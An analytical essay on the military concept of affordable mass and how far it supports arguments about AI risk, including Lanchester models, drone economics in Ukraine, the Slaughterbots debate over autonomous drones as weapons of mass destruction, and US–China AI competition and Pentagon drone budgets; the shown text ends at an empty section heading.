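# How well military affordable mass transfers to reasoning about AI risk

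## What affordable mass means and how cheap autonomy produces it

In military planning, a force has affordable mass if it can replace its combat losses as fast as it is likely to take them. In practice, that usually means fighting with many cheap systems rather than a few expensive ones. Drones brought the idea to prominence because they cost little to build and software is taking over work that used to need a trained pilot. Writers on AI risk reason similarly, often without using the term, when they argue that cheap autonomy puts mass violence within reach of a few people, that states are in an AI arms race, or that anyone who holds a capable AI model can copy it many times at little cost. Whether the military case supports those arguments depends on what makes mass affordable in war.

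### Where the terms came from

Mass is an old military principle. A Hoover Institution essay traces it from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who wanted commanders to be strongest at the decisive point, to present US doctrine. From the late Cold War on, though, the United States bought small numbers of very accurate and very expensive weapons, and for decades few other countries could compete, according to *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz 2024).

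Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap weapons that are also accurate. In *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* (2026), he attributes it to commercial manufacturing, advances in AI and autonomy, and the spread of precision guidance. Prices have fallen so far that a GPS receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980, according to *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis 2025), an article by a US Army special operations colonel.

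"Attritable" systems are cheap and replaceable enough that losing some in combat is acceptable. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air power think tank, applied the word to drones that fly a limited number of sorties in places too dangerous for crewed aircraft. According to *From Slogan to Standard* (Benitez, 2026), "affordable mass" entered public debate in 2021 as an idea about munitions. The US Air Force adopted the phrase in 2023 for its plan to fly semi-autonomous aircraft alongside crewed fighters. CSBA's *Ready Player None* puts the number of semi-autonomous aircraft at around 1,000. The phrase's meaning has since become looser, and *The Affordable Mass the Air Force Is Looking For* (McNally, 2025) uses it more or less as a name for autonomous combat aircraft.

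### A matter of rates

Mike Benitez, a former Air Force officer, wrote the article to make the term precise again. He also runs Purple Rhombus, a start-up that builds attritable drones, an interest he discloses. A definition centred on production suits his company, which sells industrial-scale production. Still, Horowitz adopted the definition within a month, and it accounts for production, which a count of cheap drones leaves out.

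Price is not part of the definition. Benitez calls affordable mass "a rate problem, not a budget problem", and arithmetic supports him. A force that starts with 10,000 drones, loses 3,000 a month and builds 1,000 a month has none left after five months, however little each one cost. He breaks attrition into expendability (whether commanders will risk the system now), replenishment (whether existing stock can cover the losses soon) and reconstitution (whether factories can rebuild the stock later). Each depends on the next, because a commander can treat a drone as expendable only if there is another in the depot, and the depot stays full only if factories keep making them.

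The F-22 fighter meets none of these criteria. The Air Force planned 750, fielded 187 and cannot buy more, so every loss is permanent and commanders use the aircraft cautiously. The F-35 is also very expensive, but its makers have built more in a single year than the entire F-22 programme produced, so a lost F-35 can be replaced. Artillery shells are designed to be expended, but the war in Ukraine used them up faster than Western factories could make them.

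Benitez's most striking case is the B-24, a four-engined bomber that was not cheap. In 1944 the US Army Air Forces lost roughly 100 to 250 heavy bombers a month, while one plant built about 650 B-24s a month. The comparison is conservative because the losses cover all heavy bombers and the output covers only one type from one factory. By the rate standard, the B-24 was affordable mass. However, the figures count only aircraft and leave out the crews, which factories could not produce.

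Benitez also cites Patriot interceptors, at $3 million each, fired at Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that fly into their targets and explode. He thinks this wastes a scarce system on a job that something cheaper should do. It is also the standard illustration of cost exchange, which compares what an attack costs the attacker with what stopping it costs the defender. In *Are We Ready?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, Horowitz describes a similar case in which the Houthi movement in Yemen sent drones worth $20,000 to $50,000 each at US ships, and the Navy shot them down with $2 million missiles. If an attacker sends ten drones at the higher price and the defender stops nine with one missile each, the attacker spends $500,000 and the defender spends $18 million. This is why Horowitz and Schwartz think an attacker can accept a success rate of 10 or 20 percent.

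The cost ratio can mislead, though, because a $2 million missile that saves a warship is money well spent. The trouble starts when the missiles run out, which again depends on how fast they are used and replaced. Horowitz writes that the US Navy used several years' worth of Tomahawk cruise missiles in the 2026 war with Iran, and replacing such weapons takes years.

### Why numbers count for so much

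The usual argument for quantity over quality goes back to equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Take two forces with A and B units. Each unit of the first destroys α enemies per unit of time, and each unit of the second destroys β. Then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that αA² − βB² stays constant during the battle. Fighting strength is therefore quality × number², and the stronger side still has units left when the other has none. Three hundred units of quality 1 have the same strength as 100 units of quality 9 (1 × 300² = 9 × 100² = 90,000), so it takes a ninefold edge in quality to offset a threefold shortage in numbers. Number is squared because a larger force fires more and also spreads incoming fire over more targets.

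A report for the RAND Corporation by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) applies this to AI. According to the summary in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the report gives an example in which 950 simpler drones narrowly beat 300 autonomous jets that have a 9-to-1 edge in lethality. The jets' strength comes to 810,000 and the drones' to 902,500, which leaves about 300 drones flying. The 9-to-1 figure comes from the German Me 262 jet against the American P-51 in 1945, and the RAND team regards it as about the largest edge possible against a serious opponent. The team also estimates that a Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. At that ratio, the price of 300 jets buys 1,410 drones, more than the 900 needed to match them.

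All of this depends on the exponent applied to the number of units. The square law holds if every unit is in range and in action, if each can aim at any enemy and switch to a new target after a kill, and if damage builds up continuously with no reinforcements. Where units can only fight one against one, or fire blindly into an area, strength is quality × number, and the drone side would need 2,700 machines to match the 300 jets. Some modellers use an intermediate exponent of 1.5, which lowers the number needed to about 1,300. So 1,410 drones win comfortably under the square law, win narrowly with an exponent of 1.5, and lose badly under the linear law.

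The square law fits drones poorly because, as Davis points out, Lanchester modelled a steady stream of bullets and shells, whereas drones arrive like missiles, in separate salvos that the other side can shoot down. Davis instead uses a model by the naval researcher Wayne Hughes, which subtracts interceptions from accurate shots before counting the damage. Ten ships that can each stop three missiles will stop a whole salvo of 30. If the enemy sends 50 instead, 20 get through, and if two hits sink a ship, the whole fleet can go down. Numbers still matter greatly, but extra weapons achieve nothing until the salvo exceeds what the defenders can intercept, and just past that threshold they can decide the battle. Hughes also found that a weaker force could beat a stronger one if it was well dispersed and shot first. Massing weapons therefore doesn't have to mean massing troops, and Davis argues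 that on a battlefield full of drones a concentration of soldiers mostly draws fire.

### What autonomy adds

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. He later wrote *Army of None* (2018) and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he explained how autonomy produces mass.

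The first step is to take the pilot out of the aircraft. The machine can then be smaller, cheaper and disposable, and the pilot survives each crash and learns from it, so a beginner can wreck 20 drones and keep flying. But remote control still requires about one person per drone, so flying 10,000 drones at once takes about 10,000 operators. If autonomy lets one person launch a hundred drones and tell them where to go and what to do, the same 10,000 need only a hundred people.

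Scharre's other point concerns marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Every extra drone needs hardware, and every extra human pilot needs training. Software is expensive to write and then almost free to copy, much as a phone costs hundreds of dollars and the next download of an app costs practically nothing. One way to write this down is

total cost = S + N × (h + w/r),

where S is the cost of developing the software, N the number of drones, h the hardware for each, w the cost of an operator and r the number of drones per operator. As skill moves out of people and into code, r rises and the labour term shrinks towards zero, while S stays the same however many drones the force flies. The hardware term does not shrink in this way. Scharre is clear about that: somebody has to make the drones, get them to the front and maintain them. Autonomy thus solves the problem that the B-24 factories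 could not, the supply of crews, and leaves the factory problem where it was. By Benitez's standard the factory problem is the one that decides whether mass is affordable.

Scharre also distinguishes swarms from large numbers of drones. Ten thousand drones could each hunt alone, but in a swarm they would coordinate, attack from several sides at once and adjust to what the enemy does. Armies have squads, companies and battalions largely because no commander can direct 10,000 soldiers individually, and a swarm would not need that structure. Scharre expected small tactical swarms in perhaps 15 to 20 years, and thought military habits would delay them more than technology would.

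There are reasons to doubt the savings in personnel. Davis notes that more drones currently require more people, since someone has to load the munitions, update the code and recover heavy ground vehicles that break down. The number of operators per drone can therefore fall much further than the total number of people per drone. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that Western countries have convinced themselves that machines will replace human mass, when machine wars will probably be easier to start, harder to end and no more cost-efficient. This forecast is based on history and theory, and the evidence from Ukraine is mixed. Drones have not removed the need for soldiers in the trenches, but they have plainly changed what a poor country can afford to use against a rich one.

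### The evidence from Ukraine

Most of the figures come from the Ukrainian side, which has a strong incentive to publish large ones. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put output at 10 million drones a year (about 27,000 a day), with a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026) in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. In late 2024 Horowitz and Schwartz gave the country's capacity as four million a year. State purchasing also grew. By October 2026 the defence ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received nearly 3.7 times as many, according to Powers (2026) in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. Those multiples measure state purchases, which can grow faster than production.

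Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September that drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Their share of casualties may differ, since one artillery barrage can wound more people than many single drones. ArmyInform, a Ukrainian military news agency, counts 302,000 Russian casualties from attack drones between January and late October in *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). Even if these wartime figures are heavily inflated, drones are now a main weapon of the war.

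The share of drones that never arrive is much less certain. Horowitz and Schwartz say only that defenders shoot down a high percentage of Shaheds. Davis calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 first-person-view drones, small drones that a pilot steers through video goggles. He assumes, without measuring it, that one drone in ten succeeds, and even at that rate the drones deliver 13 times the effect for the money. The true rate must also vary a good deal, because each side adapts to the other's jamming, often in less than 12 weeks.

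Cheap interceptors also change the cost exchange. The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that funds interceptor drones, says they cost under $2,000 each and bring down Gerans, the Russian version of the Shahed; Powers repeats the figure. At $2,000 each, stopping the nine drones in the earlier example would cost $18,000 instead of $18 million. Even if each kill took five interceptors, the defender would spend $90,000 against a $500,000 attack. Russia has responded, and *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes a year in which Russia added jet-powered drones to its raids while Ukraine built up its interceptors.

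The war in Ukraine has so far provided little evidence about how well a few people can control many drones. When Scharre spoke, human pilots still flew most of the drones at the front, and the drones did not work together. Britain has since signed a deal with Kyiv for battlefield data to develop AI swarms, which suggests that both governments think the capability still has to be built.

Comparisons between drone warfare and AI risk lean on four features, and a system can easily have some of them without the others:

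- Low cost per unit. A Houthi drone has it, and a B-24 did not.
- A replacement rate that keeps up with losses. The B-24 had it. A group that buys one batch of drones and cannot get more does not, however cheap the batch.
- Control of many units by few people. This is what autonomy specifically promises, and the war in Ukraine has barely tested it.
- A cost exchange that favours the attacker. Shaheds have it against Patriots and lose it against a $2,000 interceptor that works.

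## Cheap drones as weapons of mass destruction

The argument that cheap drones could be weapons of mass destruction depends mostly on a few people being able to control many drones, the feature of affordable mass that the war in Ukraine has barely tested. If one person can launch thousands of drones that find their own victims, mass killing no longer requires an army. Although Paul Scharre took autonomous weapons seriously early on, he became the main critic of the best-known version of this argument.

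### Scharre on swarms and home-made robots

*Army of None* came out in 2018, three years before "affordable mass" entered public debate. Its main question is what happens when an armed drone has as much autonomy as a self-driving car. In a talk about the book, which the Carnegie Council published under the same title that year, Scharre counted at least 90 countries with drones and 16 with armed drones, mostly from China. Islamic State was already using crude homemade armed drones against US troops and others in Iraq and Syria.

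Scharre thought the aircraft were easy to build. At the Naval Postgraduate School in California, he watched researchers fly foam drones so simple that high-school students could have built them. The hard part was the software that let ten drones fight ten others as a swarm. Anyone can use many shop-bought drones at once, as Kallenborn noted in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), but getting them to share information and adjust to each other is a serious technical problem, particularly for groups without a state's resources. However, drones that don't communicate with each other leave defenders no link between them to disrupt.

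Weapons that search for their own targets had spread slowly by then. The Israeli Harpy, which can circle for two and a half hours looking for radars to attack, had reached Turkey, China, India and South Korea, and China had reportedly copied it. In the 1980s the US Navy had a missile that hunted for Soviet ships, but it gave the missile up in the 1990s. Navy people told Scharre they had struggled to find a use for it, because it was expensive, a ship carried only a few, and nobody wanted to fire one without knowing where the enemy was. That objection doesn't apply to a drone that flies home if it finds nothing, or to one cheap enough to lose. Scharre expected military habits to delay swarms, but when a questioner pressed him, he agreed that terrorist groups might see things very differently.

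### The Slaughterbots dispute

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In the film, an arms company demonstrates tiny drones that recognise faces and kill the people they find. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Russell showed the film at UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. According to his 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Russian ambassador angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

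Scharre agreed that the technology was available, but in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he called the film good propaganda and a bad argument. He thought it depended on four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. In his view these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

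Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They also thought history contradicted Scharre's doubts about a ban, and that expecting an unregulated arms race to make people safer was wishful thinking. Russell and Aguirre have since argued the individual points at more length.

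Russell told Breaking Defense in 2019 that a working prototype was already possible and that the barrier was producing large numbers. He thinks governments will overcome that barrier if production stays legal. The weapons would then be as easy to get as assault rifles, but one person could launch thousands of them at once. Inspectors couldn't find everyone who makes a handful of drones, but a treaty could stop companies from making them openly, and inspectors could look for secret factories. In the later essay, Russell also discusses a compromise that would ban only small anti-personnel weapons and let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines and aircraft. He considers it better than nothing, but expects manufacturers to build weapons as close to the limit as they can and a black market to appear.

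The argument about defences was sharper. Scharre called the film's picture of helplessness a "farce", because the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and catch small drones, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also expected spending on countermeasures to grow with the threat. Russell answers that a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is good enough for an army, which can always send three. If the failures are independent, at least one of the three succeeds 99.2 percent of the time. But a closed door or a net would stop all three, so their failures would not be independent. Aguirre has a better reply, that a country would have to protect every place where civilians gather, which would be a heavy burden even if no attack ever came. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher who wrote about the film for Lawfare in 2017, shared the fear and argued that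 governments should immediately fund research on defences, including systems that need no secrecy, since nobody can put classified equipment all over a city or in the back of police cars.

Scharre thought governments could guard military-grade drones from terrorists, but that the technology for improvised ones was "already too ubiquitous to stop", with or without a ban. The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* likewise concluded that arms control was unlikely to stop determined non-state attackers. Aguirre worries more that manufacturers would sell to smaller states and that some of those weapons would end up with other groups, as when Syrian weapons went to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. If terrorists would mostly get drones this way, a ban on factory production makes sense even though it wouldn't stop people from building their own.

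*Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre's last contribution to the exchange, mentions two coordinated attacks that had already happened, one with 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. Scharre predicted bigger attacks with more autonomous drones and eventually real swarms, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction". Russell thinks autonomy removes much of the difficulty of attacking on that scale, because the drones need no supervision and one person could type a command and kill a million people. But that person would need to have the drones already, and acquiring, storing and moving them still takes an organisation.

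Scharre ended the exchange by pointing out that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, which has as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. This seems right, because all four of his points are at least partly about what governments and terrorist groups will do, and testing drones can't settle that.

### What a weapon of mass destruction is, and what a death would cost

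Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, made the case again in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person directly cause many deaths with very little supporting organisation, such as an army. With guns, tanks and aircraft, the number of deaths rises roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing, but with some anti-personnel autonomous weapons it would not. The definition covers only the attack, not the manufacturing. For example, one person might launch 100,000 drones that thousands of people had built.

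Definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" vary, and Kallenborn cites a study that found 20 in use within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, usually nuclear, biological and chemical, and so exclude new types. Others go by the damage done, and would include the airliners used on 11 September 2001. Kallenborn counts armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they could kill large numbers of people and could not adequately tell civilians from soldiers. Aguirre and Russell are more worried that such weapons *could* tell people apart. An attacker could then target an ethnic group, or all the men of fighting age, and leave a city's buildings intact, which might make mass killing more tempting.

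Aguirre also estimates the cost. He supposes that mass production brings the price of a drone down to $100, doubles it to allow for delivery, and assumes that half the drones succeed:

cost per death = ($100 × 2) / 0.5 = $400.

At that rate, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. Aguirre compares this with a nuclear warhead, which costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development. He offers $100 as a plausible price in the near future, not the price at the time.

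The estimate has no separate term for defences. If defences stop a share f of the drones that would otherwise have succeeded, the cost per death becomes $400 / (1 − f), and the number of drones needed rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − f).

| Share stopped by defences | Cost per death | Drones needed for 100,000 deaths | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| 50% | $800 | 400,000 | $80 million |
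| 75% | $1,600 | 800,000 | $160 million |
| 90% | $4,000 | 2 million | $400 million |
| 99% | $40,000 | 20 million | $4 billion |

Even stopping three-quarters of the drones changes little, because the attack then costs about as much as an expensive warhead. Stopping 99 percent changes a great deal, more because of the number of drones needed than because of their cost. The attacker would need two years of Ukraine's claimed output of drones of all kinds, which no terrorist group could make or hide. However, a defence that makes drones very poor value for money can still leave many people dead. An attacker who already had 200,000 drones would kill about 10,000 people if defences stopped 90 percent of them, and about 1,000 if they stopped 99 percent.

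The share stopped also won't stay fixed as the attack grows. Interceptors run out, as they do in Hughes's model of missile salvos, so beyond some point every extra drone gets through. A critic who replied to Aguirre on the Effective Altruism Forum emphasised shelter, which isn't used up in this way. Cheap small drones have short ranges, most people are already indoors or in vehicles, and the noise and the news would send the rest inside, so the attack would probably be over in minutes. The critic also thought that an order for hundreds of thousands of lethal drones would be a considerable industrial undertaking, far beyond any non-state group. Aguirre called this speculative and objected that it allowed for little progress in offence. But he largely agreed about terrorists, and considers small states that build or buy the weapons a far greater risk for attacks that kill a thousand people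 or more.

### Whether civilians are easier targets than soldiers

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, reopened the question in an essay for AI Frontiers, drawing on four years of drone warfare in Ukraine. Most drones at the front still have human pilots because they have to distinguish a camouflaged friend from an enemy, see through decoys and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. An attacker who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately needs none of that, so Choussat thinks it is a mistake to infer from the use of pilots that autonomous killing machines are a long way off. In Choussat's view, the technology for such an attack already exists or very nearly does, and ethics and military priorities hold it back more than engineering. Choussat expects most of the deaths to come after the first strike, because survivors could not safely go out for food or medical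 help.

The argument shows that the front line is a poor guide to how much autonomy a massacre would require, but it doesn't show that anyone could afford one. Drones that can search the inside of a building have typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. Choussat expects a disposable version costing thousands of dollars to be possible within years, if it isn't already. At $2,000 per drone, Aguirre's formula gives $8,000 per death before accounting for any defences, or $800 million for 100,000 deaths. Some states could afford that, but very few other groups could.

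Choussat is also pessimistic about defences, because the main ones exploit weaknesses that autonomy removes. Jamming, which has been the most important defence in Ukraine, cuts a drone's link to its pilot or interferes with satellite navigation, so it doesn't work against a drone that needs neither. Interceptors work better against larger drones on predictable paths than against small ones among buildings, and cities are hard to cover with nets. Several people who replied to the essay thought it underrated adaptation, since defenders can use the same advances in autonomy and will spend more as the threat grows. Defenders have often adapted to new weapons in the past, but their problem is harder here because the attacker chooses one place and they have to cover all of them, with systems that won't hurt the people they protect. The drones' short range helps defenders somewhat by limiting where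 an attack could start.

Other critics asked why a terrorist would bother with drones. Someone who wants to kill strangers can use a vehicle or a rifle, which takes no engineering and hardly any preparation that police could notice. Terrorists have had those options for decades, and the number of attacks gives a rough idea of how many people want to use them. Drones would add most to the threat where attackers are limited by something other than willingness. People who drive into crowds usually die or go to prison, whereas someone who attacks from a distance may be able to do it again. Drones can also cross a border that attackers can't, which matters a lot to Hezbollah and hardly at all to a lone extremist who already lives in the target country.

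An attack on a whole city would need money, storage, repeated testing and several people with scarce skills, and each of these gives intelligence services a chance to discover the plot. Choussat replies that terrorists wouldn't have to develop anything. Once big militaries had made autonomous drones a standard product, groups could smuggle them or get them from a sponsor, much as the Houthis came to use Shaheds. This is convincing for groups with a sponsor, but for everyone else it assumes that finished weapons, including the software, will leak in large quantities.

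Choussat expects rogue states to benefit most. A drone swarm could threaten a city without nuclear weapons, and its effects would be easier to contain than a disease and more dependable than gas. One critic suggested that weak states would mainly want swarms to deter attacks by threatening retaliation, as nuclear powers do. Kallenborn is doubtful because there are so many possible defences against drones that nuclear weapons would remain the more reliable deterrent. Drones might still be good enough for a government with no hope of getting a nuclear weapon. Even if most such governments never used them, Choussat fears that regional wars would become far deadlier once many states had swarms.

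### The four assumptions after eight years

Scharre's doubts have held up better for some kinds of attacker than for others. States now make small armed drones by the million, so a shortage of factories no longer offers much reassurance. But they make them for use against armies, and Choussat accepts that most countries have little reason to build indiscriminate ones. Scharre has been right so far that governments wouldn't mass-produce micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction. Autonomous attacks on people may already have happened, though. Russell cites a 2021 UN report according to which Turkish-made Kargu drones autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The Kargu is about the size of a dinner plate, and its manufacturer unveiled it the year the film came out.

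He was also right that defences work. Choussat writes that 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets, and that Ukraine has hung nets over miles of road. But the remark about chicken wire now seems too casual, because the drones that get through have been enough to transform the war. If only a quarter of Aguirre's drones succeeded, each death would still cost just $800. The evidence also comes from soldiers who expect drones every day, so it may overstate how well a city taken by surprise could defend itself.

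Events have most clearly contradicted Scharre on groups with state backing. He assumed that governments would try to keep weapons away from terrorists and fail, but Iran has armed the Houthis and Hezbollah on purpose. The Houthis have also kept up attacks on some of the world's best-defended ships. These attacks fit both parts of Scharre's prediction. They are larger, but the Houthis have used drones to harass and exhaust a stronger enemy, and the drones have not caused deaths on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

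Scharre's scepticism has held up best when applied to lone terrorists and small groups without a sponsor. In 2018, attackers used two exploding drones to try to kill President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, who survived. Choussat's essay cites no mass killing by an independent group with drones. Eight years without one is only moderate evidence, because software that can find and follow people has become cheap only recently. Scharre's position would look much weaker if a state began selling finished autonomous anti-personnel drones in bulk, because small groups would no longer need to build the drones themselves, which they have never been able to do.

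## Arms races and who gains power from AI

If states and the groups they sponsor are the most likely to field autonomous drones in large numbers, it matters how states compete over AI and which of them come out ahead. Scharre's second book, *Four Battlegrounds*, is about that competition. Some of the things it treats as sources of power are scarce and very expensive, which is in tension with the idea that cheap autonomy helps the weak.

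### The four battlegrounds

Scharre starts from the Industrial Revolution, when countries rose and fell according to how fast they industrialised. Coal and steel output became measures of power, and oil became worth fighting over. In a later interview with the Carnegie Council, he described his book as a search for the equivalents in AI. He settled on data, computing hardware, talent and institutions, meaning the organisations that turn the other three into something useful. Institutions may matter most, according to *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a summary from CNAS, the think tank where he works.

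He leaves out algorithms because he thinks they spread too fast to give anyone a lasting edge. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he judged China and the United States roughly even on data. China watches its citizens more closely but limits what companies may collect, and American platforms have users worldwide. The United States has a large lead in computing hardware. The most advanced chips come from Taiwan, but their makers depend on American technology, which lets Washington block sales to China. The United States also attracts many of China's best researchers, when its immigration policy allows. He saw no clear leader on institutions.

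A militia can copy drone software but can't build a chip plant. Cheap autonomy could still help the weak, because a small drone doesn't need a frontier chip. One module that steers a Ukrainian drone through the last moments of its attack costs between $150 and $620. Control of chip production would undercut this advantage only if scarce, expensive AI made drones so much better that larger numbers of cheaper drones couldn't compensate. The list also omits factories other than chip plants, which is a serious gap for anyone thinking about affordable mass.

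Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, makes a related objection in *Comment on Scharre*. He argues that controlling resources isn't enough, because a military also has to make them work together. The US Army's Future Combat Systems and the Coast Guard's Deepwater programme both tried to link many systems and failed because of the complexity. Gross also doubts that technological leads last. Germany had the best military technology at the start of the Second World War and the United States had overtaken it by the end, though only because the United States already had the scientists and factories.

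Siddarth (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, complains that Scharre avoids the phrase "arms race" while urging the United States to win one. She also says he calls for a positive agenda for governing AI but offers little of one. The reviewer in a harsher *Book review* on the forum LessWrong sees the book's account of Chinese repression, which takes up about a quarter of it, as an attempt to steer the United States towards war. That seems unfair, since Scharre's main proposals are export controls, immigration reform and faster procurement. The reviewer is more convincing in saying that Scharre underrated progress in AI, because Scharre told readers of the book not to expect robots to rise up any time soon. By 2025 he thought it "kind of bonkers" to doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, might transform society within decades.

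### An arms race in spending

An "AI arms race" can mean that rivals are spending heavily against each other, that each side has to act faster than humans can follow, or that competition makes everyone careless about safety. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, rivals could spend fortunes on well-tested weapons, or spend almost nothing and still hand decisions to unreliable software.

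Scharre told 80,000 Hours that military AI is "clearly not an arms race" by the academic definition, which is two countries driving each other to above-normal defence spending, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. The Pentagon couldn't say how much it spent on AI, so Bloomberg went through the budget and estimated that AI made up about 1 percent of it. Defence leaders said AI was their top priority, but Scharre thought their spending showed it was the F-35 fighter.

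He instead sees a race to adopt AI. He supposed that Chinese labs were six to 12 months behind American ones, and estimated that the US military was five to ten years behind the frontier. A one-year lead in the lab is of little use to a military that needs five years to adopt what the lab builds.

The Pentagon's 2026 budget request is a good test of this view. The Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 42 percent more than the year before, including $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Some of that increase is bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request brings together oversight of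 all the department's unmanned efforts for the first time.

Most of this money is for things other than AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down a slightly lower total of $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defences against unmanned systems | $14.4 billion |
| Logistics under attack | $13.5 billion |
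| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion |

The autonomy line is 0.3 percent of the $1.5 trillion. The Pentagon also pays for AI under other headings, so this figure isn't comparable with Bloomberg's 1 percent, but it shows that drone spending can surge without a surge in AI spending. A surge in drone spending is even weaker evidence about frontier models, the most capable AI systems, because private companies pay for those. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the Pentagon's share of global research and development spending fell from 36 percent in 1960 to 3 percent, so it now has to bring in technology that others develop.

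The Pentagon has also received much less than it asked for. Much of the drone money was in a $350 billion package that the White House wanted Congress to pass by reconciliation, which avoids the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that if the package failed, the department might sacrifice some traditional weapons to protect drone funding (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). By November the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee was saying that the package was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). Senate appropriators had by then moved nearly $69 billion of the White House's reconciliation request into the ordinary budget.

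Actual purchases are smaller still. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 attack drones after the first contest in its Drone Dominance Program and plans to buy about 60,000 after the second, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. It wants more than 200,000 by 2027. At the production rate Ukraine claims, Ukrainian factories would make the 90,000 drones from the two contests in a little over three days and 200,000 in about a week.

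Whether total US defence spending is above normal depends on the measure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, describes its bill as the largest annual investment of its kind in real terms, but also puts it at 3.22 percent of GDP, well below the Cold War average. China is only one reason for the spending, as the committee also names Russia, Iran and North Korea, and worries about thin munitions stocks. Scharre's "clearly" still looks right for military AI. It is now too strong for drones, and would be wrong there if Congress funded the full request and China responded in kind.

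### Speed and safety

Scharre is much more worried about speed, and does warn of an "arms race in speed". If one side's machines decide faster, the other side feels pressure to automate too, even if it distrusts the results. Stock exchanges face a similar problem with trading algorithms and can suspend trading when prices swing too sharply, but nobody can suspend a war that way. The pressure to automate doesn't require unusual spending, so the 1 percent figure isn't evidence against it.

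AI has already sped up some military targeting. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes Maven, a system that finds targets for US forces. An intelligence official said that image recognition had raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude had raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If those rates are typical, the software can propose targets far faster than the military can hit them, and the people who approve strikes have little time for each. Steckler adds that the extra speed has not brought strategic success.

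Physical movement limits how fast a war can go. Scharre estimates that a missile might take 20 minutes to arrive and that an invasion would still take days or weeks. He therefore expects humans to lose control first in cyberspace, where an attack can take seconds.

A country that thinks coming second would be a catastrophe may field whatever systems it has, even unsafe ones. Scharre thinks the Chinese military might take more risks than the American one because it feels behind, or because Xi Jinping has ordered a system into service. But the Chinese officers Scharre has talked to are sceptical of AI and want to keep control of it. Competition can also favour caution, because soldiers avoid weapons they don't trust. Steckler argues that gutting the Pentagon's testing could discourage adoption as well as endanger troops.

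Testing would help much less when one side's autonomous weapons meet the other's. Aguirre points out in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* that a commander wants a weapon to behave predictably, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons less predictable, and neither can test them against the other's software in peacetime.

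### What slows adoption

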